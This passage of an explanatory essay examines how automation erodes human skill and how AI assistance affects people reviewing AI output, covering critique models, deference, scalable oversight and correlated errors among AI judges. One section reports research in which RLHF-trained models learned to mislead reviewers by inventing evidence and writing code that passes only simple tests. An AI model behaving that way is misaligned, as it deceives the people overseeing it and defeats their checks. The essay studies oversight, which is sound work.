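An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, did compare pilots with their earlier selves. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported that they had trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months, and retested them. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, but they got significantly worse at tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing their position and recognising abnormal situations. Airline pilots who use automation do not stop flying altogether, so they should forget more slowly if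 they keep following what the computer does.

Casner and colleagues found some support for this. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots who stop following the automation lose the ability to do its work. But skill could also affect attention, since a pilot who finds navigation easy may be better able to follow the flight. Also, a pilot who was distracted that day would have done badly whatever their skill.

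### An accounting firm that forgot how to do the work

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a loss of skill that nobody noticed for years at a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. The firm used a program to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The program calculated how much value each asset lost every year and filled in the reports. This is difficult by hand because the accounts and the tax forms follow different rules. If a machine loses €10,000 of value a year in the accounts but €25,000 on the tax forms, the two differ by €45,000 after three years, and an accountant has to be able to explain why.

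After seven years, the firm retired the program to simplify its computer systems and replaced it with a less automated one. Experienced accountants then found that they had forgotten how to do the work. In an article published by Stuff, Rinta-Kahila reports that the firm learned of the problem only when a client found errors in the accountants' manual reports. The firm had to hire the program's supplier to correct the errors. The accountants slowly regained the skill by doing the work.

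Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a self-reinforcing cycle. The program took over a tedious task, so the accountants had little reason to think about how it worked. They paid less attention to what it was doing, stopped maintaining their own knowledge, and checked its results less. This made them more dependent on the program, which gave them even less reason to do the work themselves. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

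The evidence for this explanation is mostly retrospective interviews. Nobody had tested the accountants before the program was introduced, and some of their trouble may have come from learning the replacement software. The errors the client found are stronger evidence because they do not depend on anyone's memory. Although the program followed fixed rules and did not use AI, it still took over the work that had kept the accountants skilled.

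Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. He may have been right about the benefit, since seven years of saved labour could easily be worth more than a difficult period of relearning, as long as the firm could find the mistakes and pay someone to correct them. The loss of skill would have been more dangerous if the program had been making errors during those seven years, because the accountants were gradually losing the ability to recognise them.

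### Learning a skill with AI from the start

The doctors, pilots and accountants had all learned their work without the aid, but people who start with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this in a randomised experiment at Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Anthropic describes the programmers as mostly junior, though more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience.

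Half of the programmers had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, while the others had only the instructions and web search. All had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. They then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010), a difference Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. They were not significantly faster on average, because some of them spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap was in finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The researchers think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own. The typical programmer without AI encountered three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI.

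Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How the programmers used AI | Number of people | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
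| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who had the AI find and fix their mistakes learned the least. This is relevant to AI critique, which does much the same for a reviewer. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it did not help, so the effort to understand was probably what preserved learning.

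These comparisons are much weaker than the main result. The programmers chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked about concepts may have already been more curious or more able. Only two people used the highest-scoring approach, which is too few to show that it works. The scores in the table average about 51%, which implies that the group without AI averaged roughly 67%. Most of the programmers who used AI well learned about as much as people who had no AI, and only those two clearly learned more.

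The experiment lasted about an hour, and nobody retested the programmers later. The programmers used a chat assistant and didn't need to know Trio for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, because agents require even less of the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding, which is consistent with that expectation.

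*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a phase in which they could ask for simulated AI help. People who asked for help did worse once it was removed, and making help cheaper led people to ask for it more often. The researchers link the weaker results to help that replaced people's own reasoning. But people may have asked for help because they found the puzzles hard to learn, so this comparison alone cannot prove that the help caused the weaker results.

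### Do people get better through AI?

Shen and Tamkin's main result is about the average programmer, and other people may still learn a great deal from AI. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and about 37% described using AI to do work that had been beyond their reach. Developers also described learning new skills with it. But nobody tested what they could do without AI, and people can do a new kind of work with AI while learning very little. Shen and Tamkin cite researchers who compared AI to an exoskeleton after finding that consultants did data analysis with it that they could not do once it was gone.

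Competitive programming offers a better test because some contests ban AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site that does not enforce any restriction on AI, and checked who reached two international contests that supervise entrants in person. Some programmers use AI to replace practice and others use it to support practice, and Yao points out that both groups can produce the same work while they have AI. The contest results were consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting programmers who use AI to support practice and excluding those who use it to replace practice. This suggests that some people build real skill while using AI, but the programmers who practise well with AI might also have practised well without it.

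*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises controlled experiments in which AI repeatedly improved people's immediate results but left their later ability to work without it unchanged or lower, depending heavily on how they used it. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments that can measure learning involve few people, and the records that companies collect on millions of users show only what they do with AI. An employer therefore cannot tell from higher output whether its staff are learning.

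### How fast skill fades, and whether anyone notices

The clearest figure for how quickly skill fades comes from the 1971 experiment, in which four months without practice was enough to weaken the thinking part of flying. American rules reflect this difference between skills. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone by sight, but loses permission to fly by instruments after six months. If AI caused the drop in the Polish doctors' results, it did so within about three months, even though they had kept practising. Nobody knows when during the seven years the accountants lost their skill.

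There is even less evidence about recovery. The accountants had to relearn their work through practice, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues did not measure how long they took to reach their old standard. The Norwegian doctors performed at their original level after the AI was removed, so they had either recovered or never declined.

People would struggle to notice the loss themselves. In the three months after the installation, the average Polish doctor did about 34 examinations without AI. At the old detection rate, the doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients, but the actual average was about eight. Nobody could detect a change that small from experience, particularly as doctors rarely learn about the adenomas they miss. A clinic would need roughly 800 examinations before the change and 800 after to have an 80% chance of confirming a six-percentage-point fall in one doctor's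 detection rate.

The programmers had a better idea of how much they had learned. Those who had used AI rated their learning lower than the others did, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they gave these ratings just after the 14-question quiz on what they knew, whereas the accountants had no such test until the firm withdrew the program.

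## What happens when people use AI help to judge AI output?

A reviewer can become less useful without losing any skill, by agreeing with the AI more often. Researchers can detect this on tasks with known answers by scoring the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong. An overall average can hide the change, because agreeing more often raises the reviewer's score on the first group and lowers it on the second.

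Several teams have tested how well people judge language models' work since 2022. In the early experiments, researchers mainly tested whether AI critiques help people find more errors, and found that they do. In later ones, they studied what people do when the AI itself is wrong, and the results are more worrying.

### Critiques of summaries and code

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early OpenAI experiment in which paid workers listed every fault they could find in summaries of stories and articles. Some workers also received up to eight AI-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click. Other workers had written some of the summaries to be misleading, planting a hard-to-spot error in each. Workers with critiques found the planted error 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without.

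The critiques also led workers to make more invalid complaints. Workers with AI help made 0.96 valid complaints per summary, compared with 0.62 for workers without it. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of complaints valid with help and 73% without, which implies that invalid complaints rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The help was still worth having, since it added about twice as many valid complaints as invalid ones.

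Most of the complaints in the assisted group came from the AI, and workers edited only 15% of those they adopted. The 45% therefore includes errors that the AI pointed out, and it can't be used to judge whether people became worse at finding the rest. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could recognise some flawed answers without being able to say what was wrong with them, which is another reason not to treat an empty critique as a guarantee that an answer is sound.

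*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI then trained CriticGPT, an AI critic for code. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The AI then wrote several critiques of the altered code, and the same contractors ranked them. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

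The contractors judged the critiques better when they knew where the bug was. Without a known bug, they disagreed more about which critique was best, and critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse in automated tests.

The contractors who reviewed code for comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with bugs that other people had already detected, contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews were more precise than CriticGPT's because the contractors removed some of its invented bugs and trivial complaints. Even so, the reviews contained more of both than reviews by people without AI.

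Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. Deleting false alarms is useful, but it can't raise the share of bugs that the contractor and CriticGPT catch together. Contractors might have added more comments if they had reviewed the code before reading the critique, but McAleese and colleagues did not test this. They attribute the contractors' weak results without AI mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliar code libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

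The contractors also did not accept every critique. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. That is a high rate for supposedly perfect answers, but people still rejected or played down about three quarters of the objections.

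### Wrong answers that look right

Like CriticGPT, many of the systems that people review learn from human rankings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this kind of training affects the reviewer's task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they will approve of. The reviewers had no separate AI critic, but on the reading task the model's output included arguments for its own answer.

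For the question-answering task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct. For a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests. The reviewers judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two sources of human feedback, and the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one and from 47% to 70% with the other. On the programming task, that share rose by 18 points. These acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increases.

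The programming task shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. A pilot study had found that reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model produced programs that passed the reviewers' own tests but failed on harder inputs. Its code was also less readable and had fewer of the common mistakes that reviewers look for. On the reading task, the trained model invented or selectively quoted evidence for its wrong answers.

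The models were small, and the time limits were tight. Even before training, reviewers misjudged more than 40% of the reading answers, compared with 50% expected from guessing, so more careful reviewers might be harder to mislead. But the reading task used two sources of feedback, and the effect was just as large with the one that came from people who had no time limit. The planted bugs in CriticGPT's training offer some protection against the same problem, since a contractor who knows where the bug is can see when a convincing critique has missed it.

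### How deference can look like oversight

Bowman and colleagues reported the most encouraging early result. They asked people to answer difficult questions by talking with a chatbot that often made mistakes. One task used exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. The other gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which was too long to read in that time. On both tasks, people with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

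The results came from four people per task, each answering 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each of the two groups because those two people did better unaided than the model did, and the experiment was about people who know less than the AI.

Bowman and colleagues thought cross-examining the chatbot had helped. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation for part of the gain on the exam questions. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers on the others.

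A hypothetical example shows how well this can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions with four options each. Unaided, she guesses the remaining 60 and gets a quarter of them right, for a total of 40 + 15 = 55. The AI gets 70 right, and it is no better on the questions she knows than on those she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and copies the AI on the rest, she scores

40 + 0.70 × 60 = 82.

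She beat the AI by 12 points and her own unaided score by 27, but her oversight succeeded only on her 40 questions, where she used her own knowledge to correct 12 of the AI's errors. She caught none of the 18 errors it made on the other 60.

Now suppose a newer AI knows everything she knows and gets 90 questions right. She uses the same strategy and scores 90. She no longer corrects anything, but anyone who looked only at her rising score would think her oversight had improved. Copying the AI is still the best she can do if she has no other way to check the answers. But her score doesn't measure whether she could judge an answer beyond her own knowledge, which scalable oversight is supposed to make possible.

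The evidence that Bowman's participants used this strategy is indirect. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a stronger model. But people probably ask more about questions they find hard, so longer conversations would go with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. The strategy also cannot explain the gain on the story task, where people could not have known the answers in advance and the number of messages made no difference.

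### Checking for twenty minutes

Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments using two-choice questions that few people could answer from what they already knew. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions before and after talking with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 alone was right on 75% of the questions. People who only talked with it were right on significantly fewer, 69%. Those who first read AI-written arguments for both answers were right on 73%.

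The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that each person had exactly one question that the AI had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. People answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly (38%). Their overall score of 71% implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions the AI got right.

Some people did catch errors by questioning the AI. In 40 of the 72 cases, they noticed that it contradicted itself, or they worked out the right answer by approaching the question in several ways. In another 20, the AI switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong.

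The arguments for both answers made people more accurate where the AI was wrong, without clearly making them less accurate where it was right. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. The people given these arguments were also worse at judging how likely their answers were to be correct.

Participants in the main experiment had much better conditions for checking. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, a participant gave a first estimate, read an answer by GPT-4, gave a second estimate, and searched the web for about 20 minutes before making a final decision. Participants knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the participants received a list of AI-written questions to guide their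 research.

Participants' research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of the 39 participants in the second wave, who earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer. Confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so the research had some value. But when participants found no evidence against the AI's answer, they often took that as support for it. One wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

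That inference is sound only if the search would probably have found the error. For the 12 wrong answers, experts judged that only 39% of the AI's suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Participants who followed the list could therefore work hard on questions that would never expose the mistake, much as Sleipner's engineers checked only the places their software had flagged. Overall, the list did not help, as participants who had it scored 73% and those without it scored 74%.

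Participants spent about 16 hours each on research and averaged 73%, no better than the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI every time. Ten other people who used only web search also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more.

| Group | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer (control group) | 74% | 4 points |
| AI answer and suggested questions | 73% | 6 points |
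| Web search only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

Of the ten people without AI, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had it, and two others scored 50% and 58%. If the AI caused the difference, it raised the scores of people who would have done badly and lowered the scores of people who would have done well, as would happen if people deferred to a source that is right 75% of the time. Ten people are too few to be sure of this, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

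Recchia and colleagues describe the growing confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Some of it may have little to do with AI, because people who research a question without AI can also become surer of a wrong answer. The participants were not experts, and lawyers or surgeons might have recognised the errors in their own fields. Recchia and colleagues say their results apply to the simple kinds of help they tested and reveal little about the prospects of scalable oversight in general.

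### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared different kinds of help for people judging whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were factually accurate. A second AI searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average person working alone.

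The AI did much worse on sentences where its confidence was low. The researchers ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Giving people these sentences and leaving the others to the AI raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

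Ten separate groups of about 72 people then judged the sentences with different parts of the AI's output or with no help. The table gives results for the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% is estimated from the other figures.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79% | 64% | 73% |
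| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

Seeing the AI's complete output made people most accurate where the AI was right and least accurate where it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Seeing only the quoted evidence helped less where the AI was right but did no harm where it was wrong, and it was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. One likely reason is that an AI can find useful quotations and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, while people who saw only the quotations had to reach their own conclusions.

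When the AI was wrong, showing people its verdict with a confidence score or reasoning significantly reduced their accuracy, but showing the verdict alone did not. The reduction occurred even though the display included several warnings that the AI could be misleading and people were offered a bonus for accuracy. A pair of opposing AI arguments neither misled people nor helped them. Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored this display, which was by far the longest.

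An earlier study of fact-checking, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), describes the same danger in its subtitle, "Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong". Jain and colleagues report that it also found that people relied too heavily on AI explanations but not on retrieved evidence, and add that this holds even for the sentences on which the AI is least reliable.

Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the majority vote of people who had seen the evidence was 91.3% accurate, the best result in the study. Part of that gain may have come from experience, because this round was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to make a method look slightly better than it is.

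### Fewer corrections on safety tasks

A broader experiment with newer models suggests that the problem extends beyond fact-checking. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deceptive answers, unsafe plans by AI agents and biased treatment of different groups. The researchers combined three people's judgments on each item by vote.

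Without help, these groups of three were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so somebody who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%. People's errors were also less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). A person was therefore a more independent check on either model than the other model was, even though the people were less accurate.

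Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini divided the task into steps, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the remaining steps to the person.

| | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| No help (compared with Sonnet) | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 61.7% |
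| No help (compared with Gemini) | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Steps filled in by Gemini | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Of the roughly 1,370 items that Sonnet got wrong, people got about 500 right without help, but only about 280 when they saw Sonnet's suggestions. With Gemini's help, people became slightly more accurate overall, but the number of errors they corrected fell by a similar proportion, so a company that tracked only overall accuracy would have seen an improvement. Voting can cancel out individual slips, but it gives little protection against a mistake that all three people take from the same AI.

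People recognised unsafe detailed plans 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's. With Sonnet, the share of unsafe plans they missed rose from about 10% to 19%. They became better at recognising safe plans, as one would expect if the help made them approve more plans.

Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. On the deception task, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they were not following its ranking. The wrong answer may have come with a better argument, or people may have chosen it for the same reasons that the model ranked it first.

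The effects varied greatly between tasks. Both kinds of help improved accuracy by more than 30 points on the bias task, while Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on one factual test. In that test, Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it helped people, so its advice may have been less accurate than the answers it gave alone. Shi and colleagues also describe their comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of people could explain part of the change.

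They also tried to recover the lost corrections by predicting, for each item, whether to believe the person or the AI. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Jain and colleagues had succeeded with a similar approach, but they tested it on only one task, with an AI whose confidence was a good guide to its accuracy.

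### What practice changed

These experiments measured deference, not loss of skill. Most participants spent no more than a few hours on them. Recchia and colleagues' main experiment lasted several weeks, but the researchers didn't test participants without AI at both the beginning and the end. Corrections could have fallen because people paid less attention or because they judged less independently, and most of these studies can't separate the two explanations. In the DeepMind study, people spent longer on each sentence with every kind of help than without it, which makes inattention a less likely explanation there.

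The DeepMind study is the only one here that tested people from the same pool again after they had gained experience. Their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the third. Many had worked with the AI's help in between, so a few hours of AI help evidently did not stop the group from improving. But the researchers did not compare people who had practised with AI against those who had practised without it, and the better workers may have been more likely to return.

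For these more experienced people, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. The complete output with a confidence score now lowered their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74% to 70%. People had judged those sentences better than the AI from the start, and experience had widened the gap, so following the AI now reduced their accuracy more. An organisation could therefore test a reviewing tool on new staff and find that it helps, then find that it makes the same people less accurate once they know the job.

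## When does AI help make the combined check worse?

Reviewers who correct fewer of an AI's mistakes can still do better overall, because the AI finds errors they would have missed. This depends on how many errors the AI catches and how many fewer the reviewers find on their own.

### The combined catch rate

Suppose that an AI critic reads a piece of work before a human reviewer does and catches a share a of its errors. Assume for now that the reviewer acts on every correct warning. The remaining errors, a share 1 − a, reach her without a warning, and she catches a share h′ of those. The combined catch rate is

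C = a + (1 − a)h′

If she would have caught a share h of all the errors without help, the help lowers total detection when C is less than h. Solving for h′ gives the condition

h′ < (h − a) / (1 − a)

Suppose a reviewer catches 60 out of 100 errors on her own and an AI catches 50. The AI's help makes the combined check worse if she catches fewer than 10 of the 50 errors that the AI misses, or 20%. If she relies on the AI so heavily that she catches only 12% of them, she adds 6 errors to the AI's 50, and the pair catches 56 instead of the 60 she would have caught alone.

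These numbers are only an illustration, and a fall from 60% to 12% is steep. In the safety experiment by Shi and colleagues, people with Sonnet's help corrected a little over half as many of its errors as people without it. If this reviewer's catch rate fell in the same proportion, from 60% to about 34%, the pair would catch 67% of the errors, more than she would catch alone.

The table shows how the result changes with the quality of the AI. In the last column, the reviewer searches as well as she would without the AI, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

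| Share the AI catches | Reviewer alone | Pair, if she catches 12% of the AI's misses | Independent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 29.6% | 68% |
| 50% | 60% | 56% | 80% |
| 90% | 60% | 91.2% | 96% |

With the 90% AI, the pair does far better than the reviewer alone, however little she contributes. This is true of any AI that catches more errors than she does, as long as she acts on its correct warnings. But the pair misses 8.8% of errors, more than twice the 4% that an independent pair would miss. A company that compared the pair only with the unaided reviewer would see the improvement but not the additional errors that an independent pair would have caught.

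The 20% row could describe the same critic after a change in the code it checks. Suppose a newer AI takes over writing the code and makes unfamiliar kinds of error, of which the critic catches only a fifth. If the reviewer keeps her habits, the combined catch rate drops to about 30%, half of what she would once have managed alone. She would see fewer warnings, just as she would if the new code were better.

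Whether the AI appears to help depends on when somebody measures h. If years of reliance have reduced the reviewer's unaided rate from 60% to 40%, a test today would find that a pair catching 56% beats her working alone, but only because her own rate has fallen.

Researchers analysed this problem long before language models. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi modelled how often a person and a computer aid would fail together when reading X-rays for cancer in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003). A later paper from the same group, *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013), warns that common ways of assessing computer aids may not reveal when the aids make decisions worse.

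### When people reject correct warnings

People do not act on every correct warning. If the reviewer accepts a share k of them, the combined catch rate becomes

C = ak + (1 − a)h′

Now even the 90% AI can make things worse. If the reviewer still catches 12% of the errors the AI misses but accepts fewer than about 65% of its correct warnings, the pair catches fewer errors than she would alone. The formula also leaves out false alarms, so a pair with a high catch rate may still waste a lot of time on them.

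The same arithmetic works for test questions, where a is the share that the AI answers correctly. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the items. People who saw its suggestions were right on about 84% of those items and 20.6% of the others, which gives 0.653 × 0.84 + 0.347 × 0.206, or about 62%, almost exactly the accuracy of people without help. They lost about 11 percentage points by getting items wrong that Sonnet had got right, and about 6 points by correcting fewer of its errors than they would have alone, so they lost more by relying on Sonnet too little than by relying on it too much. Some of the 11 points may have come from bad advice, though, because the suggestions people saw did not always match Sonnet's answers when it worked alone.

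Radiologists have made a similar mistake. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of what they already knew.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this second mistake, which it calls correlation neglect. A doctor might see an abnormal test result and then read an AI recommendation based on the same result. If she counts them as separate evidence, she becomes too confident. In the paper's model, AI help improves a decision only if the value of the new information in the advice outweighs the harm from this double counting.

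When the doctor and the AI draw on mostly different information, even a weak AI helps her. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her worse, and only a much stronger one makes her better. With high overlap, it is never best to have the AI help her, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the doctor alone to the AI alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone eventually wins in every case if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This result comes from a mathematical model in which the overlap stays roughly fixed, but it gives a reason to ask whether a human check is worth keeping at all.

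### Separate work, shared mistakes

The independent pair is an ideal because it assumes that a person is as good at finding the AI's misses as at finding other errors. Even without help, the groups in Shi and colleagues' study fell short of this, answering 62.5% of all items correctly but only 36.7% of those Sonnet got wrong. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or Sonnet could have reached 87% if the errors had been independent. The actual ceiling was 78%, and Sonnet's help lowered it to about 72%. More of the drop from 87% to 72% came from the same questions being hard for both people and Sonnet than from Sonnet's help.

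At Sleipner, a second engineer using the same concrete code would have repeated the first one's mistake. An experiment on N-version programming showed that two people can also make the same mistake without using the same formula. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, and the system adopts the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, and ran the 27 finished programs on a million random test cases.

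Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. Given the programs' individual failure rates, two or more would be expected to fail on the same case about 126 times in the million if their failures were independent. It happened 1,255 times. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Using two universities did not help, since every shared fault Knight and Leveson identified involved programs from both.

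About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that a programmer's own testing removes many of the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If so, errors that survive one round of checking are more likely than others to survive the next.

A second program was still very useful. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random was right about 98% of the time. It failed on the same case about 2% of the time, which is more than 20 times the rate expected from independent programs. They concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted.

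### Can more AI reviewers replace the person?

Cost used to limit N-version programming, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again because AI can write programs cheaply. *The End of Code Review* (2026) applies the same idea to reviewing code. It argues that AI agents can take over code inspection from human reviewers, and suggests requiring several agents, perhaps based on different models, to agree before approving a change. It concedes that an AI may overlook the same kinds of security flaw that it tends to write.

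Extra agents add less when they make the same errors, and language models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did accurate models from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

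Newer models have not removed the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two AI responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation, ρ, of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

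n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Weaker models from outside this group made more independent mistakes. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models, so adding five of them to six leading models doubled the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But more independent judges improve a group's decisions only if they are also right often enough. On the main test, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was 93.3% accurate, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group of 11. The mixed group did better on a safety test, where the leading models were less accurate.

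Whether safeguards fail independently can make an enormous difference to estimates of a whole system's safety. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the system fails 10% of the time, just as it would with one safeguard. Real safeguards presumably fall between these extremes, but few developers know where.

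Giving a second AI different evidence may help more than choosing a different model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI worker and an AI judge that agree because both relied on the same outdated source. It also reports that, in approving payments, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes was equally safe but blocked 7.4%.

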